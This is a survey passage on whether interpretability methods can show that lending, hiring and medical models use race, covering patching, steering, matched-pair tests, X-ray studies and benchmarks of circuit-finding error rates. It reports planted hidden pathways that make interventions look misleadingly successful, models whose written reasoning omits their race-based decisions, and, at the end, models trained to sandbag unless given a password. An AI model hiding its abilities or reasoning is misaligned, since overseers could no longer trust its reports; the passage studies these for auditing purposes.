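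Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether measuring how far altered activations lie from normal ones can catch misleading interventions. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

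In a task about choosing "he" or "she", a program searched for an effective direction, as in causal abstraction experiments. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions it found relied mainly on that pathway. Two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying such interventions, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 on this task. These interventions tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones, possibly because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

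Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later neuron they examined within the range it shows on real inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For the same three kinds of pathway, this identified the misleading successes with an AUC of at least 0.82. It was much less reliable for the fourth kind, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, with an AUC of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations raised the AUC to 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but did no better than chance on the pronoun task in the largest model.

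Researchers can also try to prevent the problem during the search. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised directions that caused unusual activity in later layers. In the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the directions the model really uses, the penalty made successes rarer, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still misleading. Grant and colleagues instead trained the search to produce activations close to the average of real ones with the same values. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance from the normal distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

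It is uncertain how often this happens in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen ran standard interventions on unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual, so the 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. When they barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task in the largest model looked suspicious.

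### The comparison input and the measure

Patching reveals only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. If the actor's gloomy clip also has dimmer lighting, patching may identify the activations that respond to light. Replacing a name common among white applicants with one common among Black applicants may also change what the name suggests about age or income.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave a language model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the input either by adding random noise to the numbers representing the landmark or by substituting another landmark. They then restored activations in groups of neighbouring layers to see which groups brought back the right answer. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which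 suggested that the model retrieves the fact there, but this peak almost vanished with substitution. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. In the task with two names, certain components normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a substitution, they attended to the other name in a similar way, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Substitution is therefore usually the better choice, although the choice of word to substitute also matters. Changing the repeated name failed to reveal most of the three components that copy the answer, whereas changing the other two mentions revealed all three with almost every method.

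The choice of output measure can also cause an experiment to miss a component. GPT-2 Small has two known components that lower its score for the correct name. After a substitution, the probability of that name averaged only 0.03, so neither component could lower the average by more than 0.03, and measuring probability missed one of them. Comparing the model's scores for the two names revealed both components. A lender's expert who reported only approvals and refusals could miss a component in the same way, because a patch might lower many applicants' scores without pushing any of them below the cut-off.

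### When an intervention has no effect

A network may compute the same quantity in more than one way. Suppose a lender's model estimates race once from the applicant's name and once from the postcode. It might lower the score if either estimate indicates a Black applicant, or only if both do. To find out which, the auditor patches one estimate at a time, following Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis of such circuits.

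| Patch | Model lowers the score if either estimate indicates a Black applicant | Model lowers the score only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate from a white applicant into a Black applicant's run | No change | Score rises |
| One estimate from a Black applicant into a white applicant's run | Score falls | No change |

The model uses race in both designs, but an auditor who patched in only one direction would miss it in one of them. Ablating one estimate at a time would also tend to miss it in the first design, because the remaining estimate is enough to lower the score.

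Sometimes a second component seems to take over only after the first is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated an attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this kind of compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the component's contribution.

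Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. These counterweights were already active before any ablation, so removing the main signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like a repair.

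The explanation affects what an ablation result means in a legal case. Suppose a race signal lowers a score by 10 points and, in response, a counterweight raises it by 4. Removing the signal raises the score by 6, which is how much the score depended on the signal. If a dormant backup takes over instead, the measured effect understates the dependence. The study covers one main task and a circuit in GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

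A quantity may also be spread over many components, each with a small effect. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, while restoring five neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Testing one layer at a time can therefore miss layers that work together, although Zhang and Nanda caution that restoring layers together can exaggerate how concentrated a computation is.

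### Conditions for good evidence of use

An intervention should use values that occur naturally, and the safest source is another real input that differs only in the regulated quantity. If the auditor steers the activations instead, they should report the effect at several strengths within the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to three strengths predicted the effects of others in this range fairly well, but the response levelled off beyond it. If steering on race changes a credit score only at ten times the normal strength, the experiment reveals little about how the model treats real applicants.

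The auditor also needs to compare the result with the effect of random directions of the same size, which show how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. A placebo direction is a harder test. The auditor uses the same search to find a direction for something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the application number is odd. If the placebo moves scores as much as the "race direction" does, the search probably finds directions that move scores regardless of what they represent. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend running a method on null cases, such as random models or scrambled labels, and checking that its results get worse.

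The intervention should change only what the hypothesis predicts. Changing a model's estimate of race should move the credit score by about the predicted amount without altering the model's estimate of income. Copying $h_1$ from Ben to Ana would have failed this test because it raised the implied income. The effect should also persist when the auditor patches the whole component, which was not the case for the layer 8 direction in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at points through which all the relevant information must pass, such as the residual stream, so that none of it can bypass the patch.

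Finally, the result should hold on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and found that a search trained on only a few names could overfit. Grant and colleagues show that a patch with the expected effect in one context can produce a completely different output in another. For a credit model, the auditor should choose the strength of the intervention and record the predicted effect before testing the direction on new groups of applicants.

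A patch that doesn't change the output is not enough to show that a lender's model does not use race. If an applicant's race had been different, every internal estimate of it could have changed, so the lender's expert should patch all the known estimates together, in both directions. The expert should also show that the same method detects an effect in a copy of the model deliberately trained to use race. Otherwise, finding no effect in the lender's model may only mean that the test is too weak.

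## Whether race is used or only encoded: lending, hiring and X-ray models

Auditors don't always need to look at a model's activations to test whether it uses race. If a mortgage application signals race only through the applicant's name, an auditor can run a *matched-pair test*, submitting the application twice under different names and comparing the decisions. Several recent studies of language models combined this test with probes or interventions, and the two kinds of evidence often disagreed. For chest X-rays, nobody can produce the same image with only the patient's race changed, so researchers have had to rely on internal evidence and error rates.

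### From job applications to mortgage applications

The test comes from research on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs, randomly assigning them names common among white or Black Americans. CVs with the white names got more callbacks. An employer would notice two CVs that were identical except for the name, but a language model can assess the second without any memory of the first, so an auditor can test thousands of such pairs.

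In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 48-layer model from Google. Each application listed a name, credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and the model had to approve or deny it. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 Black names or 15 white names. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

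| | Approved with Black name | Denied with Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with white name | 397 | 12 |
| Denied with white name | 10 | 1,081 |

Only the 22 *discordant* pairs, in which the two decisions differed, say anything about the effect of the name. If the model favours neither group, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. McNemar's test asks how often 22 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10:

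$$p = 1 - \binom{22}{11}\Big/2^{22} \approx 0.83$$

A small test can produce a high p-value even when there is bias, but this sample is large enough to be informative. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black names to three-quarters of a point in favour of white names. Tripathy and Buckmann also checked the model's confidence, and found no significant difference in how strongly it favoured approval over denial.

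Changing the name changed the decision in 22 pairs, or 1.5% of the total. In 12 of those pairs, only the applicant with the white name succeeded. To find out whether race made the difference or any change of name could have had the same effect, an auditor would need to count how often the decision changes when one white name is replaced with another.

The test also detects an effect of race only if it comes through the cue that differs between the two applications in a pair. Both applications gave the same county, so if the model inferred race from the county and marked down both, the test would show no difference.

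### Steering the mortgage model

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for race in the activations. At each layer $l$, they calculated a steering vector $\mu_l$ by subtracting the average activations for the white names from those for the Black names at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The length of $\mu_l$ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They concluded that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it before answering.

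The difference seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the rest of the activations, which makes its growth less striking. It was about 1% of the size of the whole representation both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

The steering experiment used 100 of the pairs. The model approved 32 of the applications with white names and 31 of those with Black names. Adding multiples of $\mu_l$ to the activations for the 32 approved white-named applicants pushed those activations towards the Black average. At layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials. Pushing approved Black-named applicants towards the white average changed few decisions, and so did pushing denied applicants in either direction.

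The pushes were 5 to 40 times the natural difference, so this is weaker evidence of hidden bias against Black applicants than it seems. Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activations by $\mu_l$ on average, which is a strength of 1. In the matched-pair test, that change caused a net loss of two approvals in 1,500. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where +1 is the applicant's own value and −1 is the value for the matched applicant, a strength of 5 is a dose of −9 and a strength of 40 is a dose of −79. The strongest push was also about 40% of the size of the whole representation, and no name on the list moves the activations that much.

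The experiment therefore shows that this signal can change the model's decisions, but not that it normally does. Tripathy and Buckmann agree that the model did not use demographic information in the decisions they tested. They are concerned that the signal remains available and could affect decisions under other conditions.

A second steering experiment is their best reply to the charge that they amplified noise. They took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46, where steering had little effect, and added them at layer 24, where it had a large one. At a strength of only 10, the vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals, which random noise would be unlikely to do. The lopsided results of the first experiment also count against the idea that any large disturbance leads to denials. This is reasonable evidence that the direction is connected to the decision. But a strength of 10 is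 still a sizable change here, because the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24.

Tripathy and Buckmann also ran a placebo test, using difference vectors between two white names or two Black names. These changed far fewer decisions. However, the placebo vectors were much shorter, and they report no rescaling. The placebos may have changed fewer decisions because they were shorter rather than because they lacked information about race.

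They also could not find race with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing. They searched four layers for features that differed between Black and white names after accounting for credit score, income and the other details, but the top features had no apparent connection with race. The model may spread race over many features, or the autoencoder may have had too few features to isolate it. An expert who searched only for a "race feature" would have missed that the model's activations differ by race.

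The results replicated only partly in other models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two groups equally, and their race-linked differences grew across the layers. In Qwen, though, steering mainly changed decisions for Black-named applicants, and it worked in later layers. In Llama, steering produced no reliable reversals because the model put more than half of its probability on answers other than the two it was allowed to give. The difference between Gemma and Qwen could mean that they have opposite biases despite their equal approval rates, or that very large pushes have arbitrary effects that differ between models.

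For a claim of disparate treatment, the matched pairs are better evidence than the steering, because they show what the decisions depended on at realistic values. The steering results are more useful as a reason to repeat the matched-pair test whenever the lender changes the model or its instructions.

### Hiring models that pass a simple test

A matched-pair test can give the wrong answer if its inputs are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job candidates whose CVs differed only in the race or gender their names suggested. All the prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in each of four open models.

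They then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. All four models became biased. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and the largest gap in any setting was about 12. Three commercial models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

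The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Language about diversity in Meta's culture description might have explained this, but the bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed that language. One of the four open models was Gemma-3 12B, which had treated Black and white names equally in the mortgage test. Steering it towards Black names had led to mortgage denials, yet in hiring it favoured Black candidates. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different, but using the steering result to predict the hiring bias would have given the wrong direction.

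The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

To remove the bias, they calculated a race direction and a gender direction from the average activations for each group in a separate set of invented scenarios. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

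$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the list of activations, $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint. If white candidates average 2 along the race direction and Black candidates average 6, the intervention sets every candidate to 4. This is 0 on the dose scale, which lies between values that real candidates produce, so the intervention is much gentler than steering at 40 times the natural difference.

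The gaps shrank to under 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all. The bias was present in normal operation and mostly disappeared after a moderate change to the race and gender directions, which is good evidence that the models were using what those directions encode. The directions came from invented scenarios but also worked on real CVs.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue other than names. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the intervention reduced this bias too. A college also signals prestige and region, so the matched pairs alone could not establish that race was responsible. The effect of intervening on the race direction makes race a more likely explanation, because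 that direction came from data unrelated to these colleges.

The intervention also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. An auditor using that cruder method might have mistaken the damage for evidence that the models depended on race.

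Race directions do not always transfer this well between tasks. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models that decided on university admissions and job applications. In admissions, Gemma 2B's acceptance rate was about 15 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. Nguyen and Tan looked for a part of its activations that, when swapped between applicants, had the same effect as swapping the applicants' names. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that had this effect, ranged from 74% to 85% across the two tasks. Averaging this part of the activations across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%.

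But the method could fail when the prompt's format changed or the prompt stated the applicant's race outright. The part of the model it identified was also large, at 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it may have carried much more than race. A lender or employer that relies on such a method would need to test it again on its own prompts. Telling the model not to discriminate was no substitute, and in hiring it more than doubled Gemma's bias score.

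### Race cues in clinical notes

In the mortgage study, the model's activations differed by race but its decisions did not. A study of clinical notes found that models' decisions depended on race but their internal features could not explain why. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predict from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient is Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.72 in Gemma-2 9B. It responded to the words "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

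They then increased this feature while the model judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients instead changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly to produce many "yes" answers. The comparison with the white feature is more informative, since it suggests that the rise depends on which feature is increased.

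For a more realistic test, they wrote either "African-American" or "white" into the same patient's notes and asked the models about diagnoses or pain treatment. Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of model and task. In pain treatment, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

If the race features caused these differences, removing them should have eliminated the differences. Ahsan and Wallace removed seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one, but the models' preference for "yes" or "no" changed by at most 2.9%. The gap between Black and white patients stayed the same in three of the five cases and shrank slightly in the other two. Removing features from five layers at once worked no better.

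The matched pairs are enough to show that stating the patient's race affected the answers. The failed removal shows only that these features were not the main way race affected them. A vendor could not use it to argue that race had no effect. Steering had made the same kind of feature appear to have a strong influence, so an expert who reported only the steering results would have misidentified the mechanism.

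One likely explanation is that race is spread widely through these models. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) tested whether patching a model's activations could change the race or gender of patients in its descriptions of people with particular diseases. Patching one layer had less effect on race than on gender, and patching several neighbouring layers worked better.

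*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) gives another reason to be careful when deciding which neurons caused a mistake, because the most active neurons in its experiment were not the most influential. Three language models had to guess patients' race from indirect cues in clinical notes, such as the need for a Russian interpreter. Llama-3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. During these mistakes, neurons associated with indirect cues for Asian patients were more active than neurons associated with explicit words such as "Asian", but reversing the explicit-word neurons corrected more of the mistakes. The task was to report race, so the results do not show whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

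A model's ability to recognise race can also be partly separate from its biased use of race. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed selected features from Gemma-2 9B. This reduced the model's tendency to associate occupations with particular races and genders, but the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. A probe might therefore find race as easily after a successful correction as before, and an auditor who required the probe to fail would then reject a model whose behaviour had improved.

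### The dispute over X-rays

Race can't be edited in a chest X-ray the way the word "Black" can be edited in a clinical note. This matters because networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Judy Gichoya and colleagues demonstrated such predictions in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Even among patients with similar body-mass index, the AUC for chest X-rays was between 0.92 and 0.99, compared with 0.55 for body-mass index alone. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for age and breast density together. Differences in body-mass index, age and breast density therefore did not explain most of the result.

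The finding does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks had predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

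Gichoya and colleagues also tested networks trained to detect disease. They replaced the last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and the researchers warned that such networks might use race in their diagnoses.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that the test does not show whether the original last layer uses race. The new layer is a probe that can weight the same features differently, so it can detect race even if the original layer ignores it, just as an auditor could read the postcode from the lender's model that ignored it. But if disease and race are correlated, it may be impossible to separate them, and a model that does use race could give the same probe result.

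Glocker and colleagues also questioned the evidence from error rates. In one of their two datasets, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients. In the other, 38% of the scans of Black patients showed no disease, compared with 29% for white patients. When they resampled the test data to balance such differences, part of the gap in error rates disappeared.

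Other researchers kept finding a connection between encoding and unfairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that models that detect disease in X-rays and in skin and eye images encoded age, race and sex, and linked this to performance gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* introduced a test that measures the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how fair they are. *Drop the shortcuts* found that varying the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

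These results make it more plausible that the models use race, but they do not prove it. Changing the training to make race harder to decode from a model may also change what the model learns about disease. A correlation across models can suggest which ones to investigate, but testing whether a particular model uses race still requires changing the information about race inside it.

### Removing race from X-ray models

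Several studies in 2026 came closer to that experiment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. They took representations from six existing networks, removed the information a linear model could use to predict one patient characteristic, and trained a new disease classifier on the rest. If the characteristic mattered, the new classifier should do worse.

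| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the representation | Loss of AUC for disease after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Black or white race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to interpret but the most important. Race ranked 14th of 24 characteristics by loss of AUC. This result supports Glocker and colleagues' argument that encoding race is weak evidence that a model uses it.

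This experiment does not show that a deployed X-ray model ignores race. The removal was linear, and a more flexible probe could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. Training a new classifier after the removal also measures whether race is useful for detecting disease, not whether the original classifier relied on it. The AUC for disease detection can also miss a harmful use of race. Suppose a model gives two healthy patients scores of 30 and 45 and raises an alarm at 50. If it adds 10 points to every Black patient's score, healthy Black patients with the same X-rays score 40 and 55, and the second gets a false alarm. Each group's AUC stays the same because the order of patients within the group does not change.

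This kind of difference seems to be common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But when all patients had the same alarm threshold, 107 models had a significant racial difference in false positives at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of 6.

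Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had reported an average AUC gap of 0.069 between racial groups. Part of that gap may be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that even if a model performs equally well for several groups, the measured gap between the best and worst is above zero because each group's result comes from a limited sample.

Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained classifiers on representations from a network with random weights. The difference in false positives can therefore arise even if the network has not learned to extract race. Race could still be involved, because the classifier can use whatever information the random layers preserve. But an expert could not treat the difference alone as proof that the network had learned to identify Black patients.

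Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed information about race, sex and age and measured how often models labelled patients with a disease as healthy, instead of measuring AUC. With representations from the network BiomedCLIP, the gap in this error rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty range included no change. With another network, RAD-DINO, that gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

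This is fairly good evidence that demographic information contributed to the age gap. The evidence about race is inconclusive, partly because the experiment removed all three characteristics together. Even a clear drop in the racial gap could have come from removing age, since the racial groups differ in age. A flexible probe could still detect some information about race after the removal, with an AUC of 0.59 for BiomedCLIP and 0.67 for RAD-DINO.

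### What counts as a "factor that measures race"

Under the US health regulation on patient-care tools, hospitals have a duty to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure race". If any variable that encodes race counts as such a factor, the duty could cover almost every clinical model. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier researchers could predict race even from an X-ray's greyscale histogram, which records only how many pixels have each brightness. A list that included every tool that uses a blood pressure reading or an X-ray would not help a hospital decide where to look for discrimination.

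The phrase should cover more than what a clinician could recognise. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the model encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could detect. A tool could therefore use race in a way that no radiologist reviewing the same images would notice.

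Another possible reading is that a factor measures race if training made race easier to extract. Gichoya and colleagues' work suggests that training can do this for X-rays, but applying the reading to a particular disease model would require comparing that model with untrained copies. The reading would also cover a model that extracts race and then ignores it.

The phrase "use ... factors" fits better with a requirement that the variable affects the output. On that reading, Kim and colleagues' results would make heart failure a higher priority than race for a hospital checking what its X-ray model depends on. However, their method could miss non-linear uses and shifts in patients' scores. The ultrasound study also suggests that if a model predicts race only through other characteristics that happen to differ by race at one hospital, the same variable might track race there but not at another.

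Hospitals can act on some of this evidence without access to activations. For a tool that reads clinical notes, they can change the stated race and compare the answers, as Ahsan and Wallace did. They can run this test on the prompts and notes the tool handles in practice. For an X-ray tool, they can compare false alarms and missed diagnoses between groups of similar age and health. That comparison cannot show whether the tool contains a factor that measures race, but it can reveal a difference in errors that the hospital may be able to reduce by changing the alarm threshold.

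## Error rates measured on networks whose computation is known

Steering, matched pairs and feature removal sometimes gave conflicting results about the same lending or medical model. Nobody could count how often each method was wrong, because what those models computed was unknown. Peer review doesn't solve this problem. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

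US courts may consider a method's error rate before admitting expert evidence. To measure that rate, researchers need networks whose computation they already know. They can then count *false negatives*, where the method misses a computation the network performs, and *false positives*, where it identifies one the network doesn't perform.

### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know what a network computes is to choose its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs reads a string of letters and calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For "xax" the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The compiler works in six steps:

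1. It draws the program as a graph. Here the letters determine a variable called `is_x`, which determines the share.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. `is_x` is 0 or 1, and for up to three letters the share is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation into a piece of network. A feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately, calculates `is_x`. An attention layer, which moves information between positions, averages it.
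4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each variable is ready before a later step needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the activations.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

In a compiled network, the activation that holds `is_x` is known, so an experiment that locates it elsewhere is wrong. But compiled networks look very different from trained ones, because most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and no two of its variables share the same directions. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

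### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, dealt with this by training new networks to follow the compiled programs. For each network, they specified a *circuit*, the components that should carry out the task and the connections between them. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in the network and in the algorithm, and penalised the network if the outputs differed.

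That was not enough, because components outside the circuit still affected the output. The researchers therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when a swap involved only those components:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{inside}} + w\,L_{\text{outside}}$$

Here $L_{\text{output}}$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{\text{inside}}$ penalises swaps inside the circuit that don't match the algorithm, and $L_{\text{outside}}$ penalises swaps outside it that change the answer. The weight $w$ was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. The 16 main networks were trained until they passed every swap of both kinds on validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of a published circuit for choosing between two names.

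Even in these networks, the computation is not known perfectly. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zeroing is an unreliable test.

### Scores on known circuits

Several programs search for circuits automatically. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that matter to the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. From these it estimates the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs. On the 16 main networks, ACDC did significantly better than every other method tested except EAP-IG. One of the methods it beat had seemed about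 as good as ACDC in earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits worked out by hand.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), Yin, Wei and colleagues counted the errors on the same 16 networks. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which uses regression on recorded activations and makes no interventions. The table gives the totals of their counts, which are averages over three runs. The networks have 53 true connections in total.

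| Method | True connections found | False connections reported | Share of reported connections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 17.3 | 13.7 | 44% |
| EAP-IG | 26.7 | 8.7 | 25% |
| CircuitLasso | 22.7 | 7.0 | 24% |

The best method found only half of the true connections. In one network with three true connections, each method reported two false ones and none of the true ones, so two experts who used different methods on that network could both have reported only false connections.

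These tests measure whether a method can find the right connections in a network that is known to contain the circuit. A court would usually want to know whether the network contains the computation, and measuring an error rate for that question also requires testing the method on networks that lack it.

A larger comparison shows how much results vary between networks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), included one network with a known circuit. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, distinguished the circuit's connections from the others with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Patching each connection exactly, which EAP only approximates, gave 0.28, worse than random scores, although it was the best method for a similar task in GPT-2. Exact patching may have done poorly because it used fewer examples, or because some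 effects appear only when several connections change together.

### Scores without an answer key

Ordinary language models have no certified circuit to compare a proposed circuit with, so *MIB* measures *faithfulness* instead. The researcher keeps the proposed circuit, replaces everything else with activations from another input, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

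If the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's by 4 points in the full model, by 3 in the circuit alone, and by 0 in a model with nothing kept, the faithfulness is 0.75.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores of this kind identify the better of two equally large circuits. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. For circuits that four automatic methods found in language models, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

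The errors were sometimes much larger on networks with known circuits. In one *InterpBench* network, when the researchers replaced the other activations with zeros, the score ranked the true circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 71.7% of comparisons. The circuit ranked higher reproduced, on average, 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers than the other. This happens partly because the replacements feed unusual values into the circuit, so circuits that happen to be less disrupted by those values score better. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.

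*MIB* also tests methods that search a network for a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as "carry the one" in addition. Using the algorithm to guide a search for directions worked best overall. For the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 65% in its best layer, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 55% for features from a sparse autoencoder.

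*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on this benchmark. Those improvements are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no known correct answers to check against. They could come from a better search, or from the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a map is flexible enough to fit an algorithm the network doesn't use.

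### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditing exercises come closer to a real investigation because the auditors don't know what they will find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One group trained two models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second group had to identify the sandbagging models.

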